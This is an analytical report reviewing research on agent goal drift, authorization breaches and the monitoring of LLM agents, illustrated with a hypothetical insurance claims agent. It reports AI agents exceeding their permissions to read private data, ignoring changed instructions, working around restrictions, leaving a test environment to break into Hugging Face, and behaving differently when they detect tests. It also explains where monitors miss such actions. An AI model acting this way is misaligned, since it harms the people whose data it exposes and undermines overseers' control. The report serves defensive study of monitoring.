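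These scores show that pressure changes behaviour, but they are weaker evidence that time does. The score is cumulative, and two of the models scored above 0.9, so on average they invested less than a tenth of their total budget in line with the goal. If the budget was the same every quarter, they can't have fully followed the goal for even the first three of the 30 quarters. An agent that gives in that quickly would have been too easily persuaded from the start.

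In a second, more informative setting, the agent had to pursue the other goal temporarily, for example by buying profitable stocks to build up the fund's value. It then had to notice when the fund had passed a threshold and switch back to cutting emissions. Arike and colleagues varied the length of the first phase, up to 64 quarters, but always tested the agent over the next ten quarters. Agents departed further from their goal after longer first phases. Because only the length of the first phase varied, this is evidence that agents' behaviour changes within a run.

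A claims agent could face a similar situation after a storm. Suppose the insurer tells it to pay emergency claims before checking the invoices, until the backlog falls below a hundred. After sixty such payments, the agent might keep paying before it checks, even though the backlog has gone.

The models differed a great deal. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from its goal after a first phase of only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs in which the goal changed, some with more than 90,000 tokens of history, and was only slightly slow to sell the old ones. Across the models, failing to sell old stocks was a bigger problem than buying wrong ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku bought almost only the right stocks but kept more of its earlier holdings as the first phase grew longer. A monitor that checked only the agent's actions, and not its failures to act, would have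 missed most of this drift.

To test whether length alone caused the departures, the researchers replaced the first phase with a single message that repeated one token until it was equally long. Most scores were much lower than with the real history. Next they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own replies with random strings. The departures grew with the number of such replies, as if the agent were copying its own past behaviour. Most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the evidence only suggestive. If the explanation is right, many letters from one customer are less of a risk than a long series of the agent's own similar decisions.

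### Newer models and inherited histories

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their score uses the money invested for and against the goal at step t:

drift at step t = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money for the goal − money against it) / total budget

The score is 0 if the agent's whole budget serves the goal, 1 if all of it works against the goal, and 0.5 if the agent splits it equally between the two. Because the score measures the current portfolio, it returns to 0 when the agent corrects itself, so a brief lapse doesn't look like a lasting departure.

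Over 30 quarters of fairly heavy pressure, GPT-4o mini drifted again, while the newer models (GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5) showed no drift apart from minor fluctuations. The instructions were more explicit than in the original study, which may have helped the newer models, but GPT-4o mini drifted with the same instructions.

The result was different when newer models took over a portfolio from GPT-4o mini, which had drifted for 30 quarters. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly continued in the wrong direction. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before acting usually recognised the correct goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently recovered. All the models took over from the same GPT-4o mini run, so a different run might have produced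 a different ranking.

Companies create such handovers whenever a cheap model starts a job and a stronger one finishes it, or one agent passes a half-finished claim to another. The experiment shows that a bad history can mislead a model that would have behaved well from a clean start. It doesn't establish how often a good model would produce such a history itself, though the 30-quarter test suggests this would be rare in this environment.

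Some of the apparent drift came from the instructions. One version didn't explicitly say that the agent's budget included the stocks it already held. With that version, GPT-5-mini failed to return fully to its goal, but it consistently did when the instructions made this explicit. The wording was unclear from the first step, so part of the score measured a constant fault.

When agents had to switch goals, most of the models scored worse after a first phase of 32 quarters than after one of 16, whether the history was their own or GPT-4o mini's. This agrees with the earlier study and is the best evidence in either study that a growing history can make an agent follow its goal less closely.

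The researchers also changed the goal in the original instructions after 15 quarters without telling the agents. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept maximising profit, although the instructions now told them to minimise emissions. If the insurer edited its agent's instructions in the middle of a long run, the agent might ignore the edit in the same way. A monitor that compared the agent with its own past conduct would not detect the problem, because the agent's behaviour would not have changed.

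To see whether the results carried over to other work, Menon and colleagues had agents order the queue in a simulated emergency room. The instructions were to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths pushed the agent to rank patients by the severity of their condition instead. They measured drift as the share of possible misorderings that appeared in the queue. Most of the newer models again resisted the pressure, though less steadily, and all except Qwen3-235B recovered well after taking over from GPT-4o mini under pressure. The difference may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio. Each experiment used only five seeds.

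In this test, an agent that treats the sickest patients first counts as drifting. Many people would prefer it to an agent that sticks to its assigned goal. The score measures only distance from that goal, so a high score doesn't show whether a hospital's patients are worse off.

### Whether departures level off

If small errors feed on themselves, an agent should get steadily worse as a conversation goes on. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that it settles at a stable level instead. At each turn t, they compared the probabilities that a test model assigned to possible next tokens, q_t, with those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, p_t. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ:

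D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t)

In the first test, three smaller models repeatedly rewrote a passage as three bullet points in a formal tone, within a word limit. Over eight turns, the user made increasingly conflicting requests, such as for a personal anecdote. The second test used τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service in shops and airlines. The test models played the customers, while the agent's replies stayed fixed. Divergence fluctuated in both tests but did not keep rising.

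The researchers explain this with a restoring force that pulls the model back when it strays too far. They fitted the change from one turn to the next as

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b × D_t + noise

and took a negative b as evidence of the force. But b would also be negative if nothing pulled the model back. Suppose divergence simply varies at random around a constant level c. Then D_{t+1} = c + noise, whatever D_t was, and subtracting D_t from both sides gives

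D_{t+1} − D_t = c − D_t + noise

A constant level with noise has a slope of exactly −1. Without reminders, the fitted slopes were close to this for GPT-4.1 (−0.96) and Llama 3.1 70B (−1.05), while the slope for the smaller Llama 3.1 8B was −1.43. These fits therefore provide little evidence that a departure built up and then stopped growing. A small model may differ from GPT-4.1 by about the same amount from the first turn, which would not be drift.

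Dongre and colleagues also tested reminders of the original goal. In the customer simulations, reminders lowered average divergence by 6% to 12%, and a model acting as judge rated the responses higher. The effect on the estimated stable levels was less consistent. With reminders, the level fell from 20.4 to 17.6 for Llama 3.1 8B but rose from 14.8 to 15.7 for Llama 3.1 70B. The fitted slope for the 8B model with reminders was −2.44. Taken literally, that slope means divergence would swing further from the stable level each time instead of settling there.

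Reminders can help even if agents don't drift. A claims agent that has overlooked an instruction in one run out of five since the day it was deployed would probably do better if the software repeated it. An improvement after a reminder therefore doesn't show that the agent had been getting worse.

The paper is still useful evidence against the assumption that long conversations must end badly. The flat results of the newer trading agents are stronger evidence than the fitted equations, because those agents had 30 steps in which to go wrong. Neither study provides much evidence about jobs with several hundred steps.

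### Constraints that get lost in long runs

An agent may keep its goal but lose a restriction on how to pursue it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, call this constraint drift when it happens in multi-agent systems. In one of their examples, the rule "do not delete outside auth" protects files outside one folder of a software project. After the system summarises its record, the rule becomes "clean up irrelevant files", and the next agent may delete those files. They also describe permission to read turning into permission to edit as one agent passes work to another.

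These mechanisms are plausible, but the paper's data are about privacy leaks instead. The researchers replayed 4,979 recorded runs from AgentLeak, a privacy-leak benchmark with tasks from healthcare, finance, law and business. They counted the runs in which information that should have stayed private appeared in each of three places.

| Where private information appeared | No filter | Filter on final output only |
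|---|---|---|
| Final output | 27.2% | 2.9% |
| Messages between agents | 68.8% | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | 46.7% | 46.7% |

An insurer that read only the letters its agents sent to customers would miss most such leaks, and a filter on those letters would make the system look much safer than it is. The replay is good evidence that the fault is common, but it gives no evidence that the fault develops over time, because the figures would be the same if every agent had leaked in its first message.

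Context compaction is the clearest way a constraint could disappear without anyone editing the instructions. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, cite earlier work on constraint loss under compaction. They could not test it because each message in their logs reached the next turn unaltered, so there was no summary to compare with an original.

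A test would need at least three versions of the same long run. In one, the agent keeps the full record. In another, the software replaces the early part with a summary. In the third, it does the same but adds the constraint back word for word. If the agent violates the constraint only with the plain summary, compaction caused the violation. If it violates the constraint in all three, compaction was not the cause. The experimenters would also have to check whether the summary still contained the constraint, because an agent can ignore a constraint that is still in its record. Li and colleagues' replay includes no such comparison, so it can't show how often compaction removes a constraint or how much that matters.

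### Breaches that recur from run to run

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that exceed their authority because doing so seems helpful, with no attacker involved. In its example, a user asks for a follow-up email. The agent already has the contact record it needs, but it also looks through private customer history and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft. The claims agent's searches of the email archive are very similar.

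The researchers built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that takes some effort and an unauthorised shortcut, and tested 13 models over 25,207 runs. With ordinary tool calling, the share of runs containing a breach ranged from 2.9% for Llama 4 Maverick to 60.5% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Models that completed more tasks generally breached more often. Llama 4 Maverick completed only 27% of the tasks, so it had few chances to breach, which makes its low rate less impressive.

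These rates don't describe everyday work, because the researchers kept a task only if an unauthorised shortcut tempted the agent in at least two of eight trial runs, split between two models. One of those models was Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, so the selection may have contributed to its high breach rate. For 86% of the tasks, at least one of eight models finished without a breach, so most tasks didn't force an agent to overstep. But a person who checked 20 tasks found the permitted route feasible in only 70% of them.

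A run counts as drift here if it contains a single breach, even at the first step, so the agent need not have behaved better earlier. This definition fits the security view of drift, in which the standard is what the owner authorised, but it doesn't establish whether anything changed.

The repeated runs help to answer that. Each model attempted the tasks four times, and the researchers compared the share of runs with a breach to the share of tasks with a breach in at least one run. Dividing the first by the second shows how often breaches recurred on the tasks where they occurred at all. The result was 83% to 86% for the three models with the highest breach rates and about 44% to 77% for the other ten.

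Such figures are bound to look high, because a task enters the calculation only after a breach. It helps to compare them with a simple alternative in which every task is equally tempting and each run is independent. The expected recurrence would then be

p / (1 − (1 − p)⁴)

The last column of the table gives this value for five of the models.

| Model | Runs with a breach | Tasks with any breach | Observed recurrence | Expected if all tasks were equally tempting |
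|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 57.1% | 66.2% | 86% | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 60.5% | 72.9% | 83% | 62% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 54.7% | 65.3% | 84% | 57% |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 43.4% | 56.5% | 77% | 48% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.9% | 6.7% | 44% | 26% |

Breaches recur on the same tasks much more often than chance would predict. Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, stayed within bounds in all four runs on about a third of the tasks and overstepped in most runs on the others. This looks like a stable disposition to respond to particular temptations. Every run started afresh, so one run could not have influenced the next.

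Cao and colleagues also point out that each model's overall breach rate varied little between rounds, with a standard deviation below two percentage points. This is weaker evidence, because the average over 648 tasks would have a standard deviation of no more than about two points even if chance alone decided whether each task ended in a breach.

The agents might still drift within each run, in the same way each time. Breaches involving data were most common between about 20% and 50% of the way through a run, while agents tended to expand the task or continue beyond its intended end later, at around 60% to 80%. This timing partly reflects where the researchers placed the temptations, which was in the results of earlier, permitted tool calls. An agent also can't continue beyond the end of a task until it is near the end. To detect whether agents become less disciplined during a run, the researchers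 would have to offer the same shortcut at step 3 in some runs and step 30 in others.

A constant disposition can still look like drift to the insurer. Suppose none of the January claims mentions earlier correspondence, but in May a large repair firm adds "see our previous emails" to its invoices. The agent starts searching the archive, and the insurer sees a new behaviour in the monthly log. The agent would have done the same in January if an invoice had contained that line. Only the claims have changed, and the insurer could have discovered the disposition before approval by including a few invoices that mention earlier emails in its tests.

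Restoring the January version would not stop the searches, because that version has the same disposition. Clearer instructions or narrower access to the archive would be more likely to stop them.

### A simulated fall of 42%

Rath reports the most alarming figure for long-term drift, a 42% relative fall in task success, from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures are projections from 847 simulated workflows in business automation, financial analysis and compliance.

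To identify drift, he uses his Agent Stability Index, which has no connection with the ASI codes in OWASP's list. It is a weighted sum:

Agent Stability Index = 0.30 × response consistency + 0.25 × tool use + 0.25 × coordination between agents + 0.20 × behavioural boundaries

Each part is the average of three measures on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means perfect stability. Rath computes the index over rolling windows of 50 interactions and reports drift when the index stays below 0.75 for three windows in a row.

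The 42% comes from comparing simulated systems that scored below 0.70 on the index (drifted) with others that scored above 0.85 (stable). Rath reports that the drifted systems needed 0.98 human interventions per task, against 0.31 for the stable ones, and had nearly six times as many conflicts between agents. The comparison is partly circular, because the index includes how often people have to step in and how often the agents agree. Sorting systems by the index therefore tends to put those with more interventions and conflicts in the drifted group.

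A simulation also can't establish how real agents behave unless somebody has checked its assumptions against them. A simulation that assumes errors cause more errors will produce a decline that speeds up. The index in Rath's results falls faster over time, by 0.08 per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 later. The low p-values in his tables aren't evidence about real agents, since they only compare one group of simulated workflows with another, and running more simulations can lower them.

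The same applies to his estimates that drift becomes detectable after a median of 73 interactions and that three remedies together reduce it by 81.5%. He describes the results as projections, but his limitations section refers to data from "enterprise applications in financial services" and observation windows of up to 18 months. A reader who started with that section could easily mistake the simulation for a study of deployed systems.

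Rath's list of measures may still help someone decide what to log. The 42% figure is a hypothesis, so an insurer should not use it to estimate its losses.

### Evidence across weeks of runs

The trading experiments provide reasonable evidence that behaviour can change within a run as the record grows, especially when the agent has to stop doing what it has done many times before. The effect varies greatly between models and was small in several newer ones. There is much less evidence about change from one run to the next.

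If the model, the rest of the agent and the systems it uses all stay the same, and the agent keeps no memory, every run on a given claim starts from the same point. Such an agent can't drift across runs, though its results will still vary by chance. Drift across runs requires something to survive from one run to the next, such as notes, edited files or records that the agent itself has changed. The experiments described earlier in which researchers gave agents biased memories show that notes can alter behaviour, but not how quickly ordinary notes that an agent collects at work would do so.

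None of the studies discussed here follows a deployed agent over weeks or months. Hafez and colleagues come closest to ordinary use. They studied 58 conversations between one person and language models, the longest of which had 1,402 pairs of turns. The models were answering messages rather than carrying out an organisation's work. The researchers measured how strongly each message shaped the next, but they did not compare later periods with an established baseline, which they say is necessary to measure drift.

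Measurements on deployed agents would also have to account for unannounced updates. An insurer could replay its fixed set of claims every month, once with the agent's accumulated memory and once with an empty one. If the results change only with the accumulated memory, that memory is the likely cause. If they change with both, the cause is probably in the model or the tools, and the insurer can't count the result as drift in an agent that nobody has updated.

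## What monitoring can detect

An insurer that replays a fixed set of claims through its agent each month can detect changes only in how the agent handles those claims. If none of them comes from a particular garage, the replay won't reveal that the agent has begun to pay that garage without opening its invoices. The insurer has to monitor live runs to notice this, and what it can detect there depends on the number of runs as well as the quality of the monitor.

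### From a log entry to a decision

Monitoring starts with a record of each action. When the claims agent orders a payment, the software should log the time, the tool and the amount. It should also log the current versions of the model, instructions, tools and permissions, and the notes supplied from memory. Without the version records, an analyst who sees payments change on 14 June can't check whether somebody reworded the instructions that morning.

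Software then summarises the log, and a poor summary can hide a serious change. Suppose one garage receives 2% of all payments and the agent stops opening that garage's invoices. The share of payments with an opened invoice falls from 100% to zero for that garage, but only from 100% to 98% overall, a drop an analyst could easily overlook.

Next, the software compares the summary with a baseline, preferably a fixed one because a rolling one can hide a slow change. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the software raises an alarm and a person reads some of the runs. The cause may be a change in the agent, a change in the claims, or gaps in the log.

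If the agent has changed, the insurer can restrict it, for example by withdrawing its power to pay that garage. It can also roll the agent back, in this case by deleting the notes about the garage. Or it can accept the change, but then somebody should record who accepted it and why, and approve a new baseline.

### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the insurer forbids the agent to read letters between customers and their lawyers, and the agent does so in 1% of runs in January. The insurer wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2% (the test's power), and accepts a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed. With p₁ and p₂ for the two rates, the number of runs it needs in each period is about

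n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change. With rates of 0.01 and 0.02, n is about 2,300, so the insurer would on average be comparing 23 forbidden readings with 46.

If people have to check the runs and can manage 200 a month, each period lasts nearly a year. With one-month periods of 200 runs each, the rate would have to rise from 1% to about 6% for the test to have the same power. An underwriting agent that handles 50 applications a month would need periods of nearly four years to detect the doubling.

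If the insurer establishes the January rate very precisely, for instance through many runs before approval, it needs only about 1,000 runs from the later period. Running a thousand different claims is more informative than running the same twenty claims fifty times each, because breaches tend to recur on the same tasks, as Cao and colleagues found.

Comparing rates between periods is impractical for rare, serious acts. If an agent sends a customer's file to a stranger once in 10,000 runs, detecting a doubling of that rate takes about 235,000 runs in each period. The insurer should therefore investigate every such act instead of waiting for a trend. At the original rate, there is only an 18% chance of seeing one in 2,000 runs, so a month without one is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

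Testing more measures raises the chance of a false alarm. If the insurer tests twenty independent measures at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the twenty tests brings this back to about 5%, but the test on lawyers' letters would then need about 4,400 runs in each period instead of 2,300. The more measures the insurer tests this way, the longer it takes to detect a change in any one of them.

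### Checking after every run

The calculation above assumes a single test at the end of each period. An insurer that repeats the test every week until it detects a change will raise far too many false alarms, as Li found when testing for changes in a judging model. Sequential tests avoid this problem, so an insurer can test as often as it likes.

A simple version keeps a running score, which starts at 1. After each run, the software multiplies the score by the probability of that run's result at a 2% rate, divided by its probability at a 1% rate. A run with a forbidden reading doubles the score (0.02/0.01), and a run without one reduces it by about 1% (0.98/0.99). The alarm sounds when the score reaches 20. If the true rate stays at 1%, the chance of the alarm ever sounding is at most 1 in 20.

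Five forbidden readings in the first 50 runs would be enough to trigger the alarm. If the rate of forbidden readings is 2% from the start, the alarm takes roughly 800 runs on average, which is not much sooner than the end of the period. But if the rate is 10%, it takes only about 55 runs, and the insurer doesn't have to wait for the period to end.

The score is slow to detect a change that comes late. After 1,000 runs at the normal rate, it will typically have fallen to about 0.04, and it has to recover from there before it can trigger the alarm. The insurer can solve this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. But the 1-in-20 guarantee then no longer holds, because the monitor will eventually raise a false alarm even if nothing changes. The insurer instead has to choose a threshold based on how many false alarms a year it can tolerate.

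### Rules, counts and a second model

The insurer can monitor the agent with rule checks, action statistics or a second model that reads its runs. They fail in different ways.

| Monitor | What it is good for | What it can miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checks, such as "open the invoice before paying" | Catching the first breach | Anything nobody wrote a rule for | Writing and updating the rules |
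| Action statistics, such as the share of runs with an archive search | Noticing a change nobody expected | Rare acts, and the same action for a different purpose | Many runs and a good baseline |
| A second model that reads whole runs | Judging what a series of steps is for | Faults unlike those it has met before, or those that look authorised | Computing, false alarms and checks on the model itself |

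Hafez and colleagues draw a similar comparison and note that monitors fitted to past runs can miss drift that occurs under different conditions. They also say that their own measure of drift has no tested alarm threshold, false-alarm rate or detection delay. An insurer should ask for those three figures before buying any drift score.

Action statistics can consider several actions together. *SafetyDrift* (2026) treats the agent as a black box and models the safety implications of its observable actions. This approach might suit the case in which the agent settled a claim in five payments, each below its limit.

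Researchers disagree about how much of an agent's record a monitoring model should read. *Monitoring Monitorability* reports that monitors that can read an agent's written reasoning work better in practical settings than those that see only its actions, though changes in training may weaken this advantage. Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Code, its coding agent. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier, a second model that reads only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls and decides whether to block an action before it takes effect. When Anthropic added the agent's messages and the tools' outputs, the classifier became worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user wanted. Anthropic suspects that the longer record was harder to read and that the agent's account of events influenced the classifier's decisions.

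The two findings are compatible because Anthropic's classifier checks whether the user authorised an action, and the agent's reasons matter less for that than for detecting a hidden aim. Anthropic regards the two kinds of monitoring as complementary. In the insurer's case, a monitor with access only to tool calls could detect that the agent paid without opening an invoice, but not that it paid £540 on an invoice for £450.

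### Detection rates and false alarms

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMonitor-Bench*, tested 22 language models as monitors on 3,010 samples, half of them showing misbehaviour and half acceptable. They used two measures:

miss rate = misbehaviour the monitor passed / all misbehaviour

false-alarm rate = acceptable behaviour the monitor flagged / all acceptable behaviour

Most models that did better on one did worse on the other. Anthropic's figures show the same trade-off within one system. Its classifier first applies a fast filter that leans towards blocking, then reconsiders any flagged action in a slower stage that reasons about it. Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls by its employees, 52 real actions that went too far, and 1,000 generated attempts to send out private data.

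| Version | Acceptable actions blocked | Real excessive actions missed | Generated data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter only | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, it treated a request to "clean up" some work as permission to overwrite the work's history.

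Claude Code's auto mode did much worse than Anthropic's figures in a test that used closely matched authorised and unauthorised targets. It missed 115 of 142 excessive actions and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones, according to BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary. The difference mainly reflects how ambiguous the tasks were. An insurer with vague rules about the email archive can expect results closer to these than to Anthropic's.

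When out-of-bounds calls are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor has a low false-alarm rate. Suppose the claims agent makes 100,000 tool calls a month, of which 100 are out of bounds, and the insurer's monitor performs like the two stages of Anthropic's monitor combined. It would catch 83 of the 100 but also flag about 400 acceptable calls, so more than four in five alarms would be false.

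*Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing* (Yan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that between 39.4% and 57.9% of alarms were false across four combinations of monitor and dataset. The share would probably be higher in ordinary work, where unsafe runs are rarer than in a benchmark. Raising the alarm threshold did not help, because the monitors gave false and genuine alarms similar scores. The paper instead proposes a separate model that ranks alarms by how likely they are to be false. If reviewers can check only 5% of the alarms, this model finds a third more false ones than the best earlier method the paper tested. The ranking helps to clear a backlog, but a team looking for breaches would want to start with the alarms least likely to be false.

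False alarms also make trends harder to detect. If Anthropic's rates applied to whole runs, detecting a rise in breaches from 1% to 2% would take about 3,700 runs in each period with both stages, and about 19,000 with the fast filter alone. The fast filter catches more breaches, but it also raises so many more false alarms that the increase is harder to detect. A monitor tuned to stop individual acts can therefore be poor at measuring drift.

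Unfamiliar faults are even harder to detect. Yang and colleagues trained a small model on 153,581 examples of known misbehaviour that was fairly easy to produce, and it improved mostly at detecting similar misbehaviour. *TrajAD* (2026), which created faulty runs by altering good ones, reports that general-purpose models struggle to tell the two apart. All these tests measure whether a monitor can recognise a bad action or run, but none measures how long it takes to detect a gradual change, which is what an insurer worried about drift most needs to know.

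### When the monitor changes

An update to the monitoring model can look like drift in the agent. If an update raises the monitor's false-alarm rate from 0.4% to 1.4%, the share of flagged runs rises by about one percentage point, much as it would if breaches had doubled.

Updates can also make a monitor better overall but worse in places. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into real coding runs. On a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier Anthropic had strengthened caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. An insurer comparing alarm counts from before and after the update would have seen a rise even if the number of attacks had stayed the same.

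The insurer should log the monitor's version with every verdict and apply Li's regrading check to each new version. A new version of the agent's model may need a similar check, because it could be harder to monitor than the old one. OpenAI has released tests for this and published results for several of its models.

### What operators have reported

Most published experience comes from AI companies that monitor their own agents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model was more persistent than its predecessors and sometimes worked around restrictions that would have stopped earlier models. OpenAI's tests before deployment had not revealed this. The company paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reads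 the whole run and can pause it. The user can let the model continue if the alarm was false.

OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember better helped. This supports the view that agents can drift within a run, although OpenAI's account gives no figures.

OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI gave no numbers, so outsiders can't tell how large the improvement was. It also acknowledges that the model may not misbehave in the same way on each replay. Still, the account is good evidence that monitoring a limited deployment can reveal faults that tests have missed.

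OpenAI admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that its monitoring, which already covered internal coding agents, had not covered every training run or use of a model with tools. In the expanded system, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. For the most serious alarms, staff have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

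Pausing an agent until someone reviews the alarm is a good rule, because the agent can't continue the misconduct if the review is delayed. An insurer could apply the same rule to payments. It couldn't copy the detectors that read a model's internal activity, though, because a company that rents a model usually has no access to that activity.

People often approve dangerous actions when they have to review one request after another. Anthropic reports a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and met one clearly dangerous command among the agent's ordinary requests for permission. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests.

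The vendor ran this study on a feature it was promoting, and the testers had less at stake than developers working on their own projects. But the decline during a session should seriously concern any insurer that relies on staff to approve every payment. Showing staff fewer requests would probably help more than telling them to pay attention.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is weaker. Among sessions its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a severe harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. Users chose the mode, so the two groups of sessions may have involved different kinds of work.

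### The price of continuous monitoring

In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) called for continuous monitoring of agents' behaviour, decisions and tool use, after OpenAI's models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It also asked for comprehensive logs, alerts, and ways to halt agents or reverse their actions. These requests are sensible, but the statement doesn't discuss their cost.

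OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the activity it monitors, though this varies widely. Human review can cost an ordinary company more than the computing. If each of the 483 alarms in the earlier example takes fifteen minutes to review, reviewers spend about 120 hours a month, most of it on acceptable actions.

Blocking an action can be less disruptive than asking a person about it. When Anthropic's classifier blocks an action, the agent usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission, so most false alarms require only one more attempt. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions.

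Privacy also limits monitoring. For its study of real use, Anthropic examined only sessions from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data. The insurer's logs could contain medical reports and letters to lawyers, so a monitor meant to stop the agent from reading such letters might expose them to several reviewers. Leaving tool outputs out of the monitor's input, as Anthropic does to protect its classifier from hidden instructions, would also reduce this exposure.

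The insurer could log a reference to each document instead of its text. It could then delete a letter when the law requires and still have a complete record of the agent's actions. But after that, nobody could find out which sentence in the letter had influenced the payment.

Continuous monitoring can be closer for some steps than for others. The insurer could check every payment against a set of rules and have a second model read every run that moves money, plus a random sample of the rest. People should also read a few runs that raised no alarm, because otherwise the insurer won't learn what the monitor misses.

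### What an auditor can check

Many of the frameworks' requirements concern whether monitoring exists, which an auditor can check fairly easily. It is much harder to check whether the monitoring would detect drift.

| Requirement or recommendation | What an auditor can check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs (EU AI Act, high-risk systems) | Whether a test action appears in the log | Whether the logged events would reveal a slow change |
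| Six months of logs (EU AI Act, deployers of high-risk systems) | The date of the oldest log | Whether drift began earlier |
| Continuous monitoring (Australian Government addendum) | Which agents and how many runs the monitor covers | How much goal drift should raise an alarm |
| Documented performance monitoring (ISO/IEC 42001) | The documents and monthly results | Whether "performance" includes the steps before a decision |
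| Kill switch (OWASP entry ASI10) | How long a drill takes | Whether anyone would notice the problem in time |

GovAI, a research organisation, studied monitoring that takes place after an agent has acted. Its paper *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains why the detection rates that companies publish don't establish what monitoring can detect. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag artificial attacks, but not how many of those flags pass later filters and reach a person. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every case that employees flagged independently, but this shows little about subtler cases if employees notice only obvious ones.

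Losses at each stage compound. If a monitor flags 90% of attacks, filters pass on 80% of those, and reviewers recognise 70% of what they receive, only about half of the attacks lead to any action. GovAI therefore wants companies to report the share of activity they monitor, the share of artificial attacks that reach reviewers, the share that reviewers escalate, and the delay before detection. An insurer could give its auditor the same figures for the claims agent.

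Outside assessors can obtain more information than the public does. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the AI evaluation organisation METR received non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI about how they monitored agents internally. But the companies could redact this information or withdraw without public notice, and METR says it didn't design the exercise to provide robust accountability.

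An insurer's auditor could test the monitoring by planting faults, for example by adding 50 recorded runs with unopened invoices to the monitor's queue without telling the reviewers. Even if all 50 reached someone who recognised the fault, the true miss rate for such runs could be as high as 6%, and the result would be weak evidence about other faults. This method also tests only the monitor and its reviewers. A live trial would test the agent too, but some models behave differently when they detect a test.
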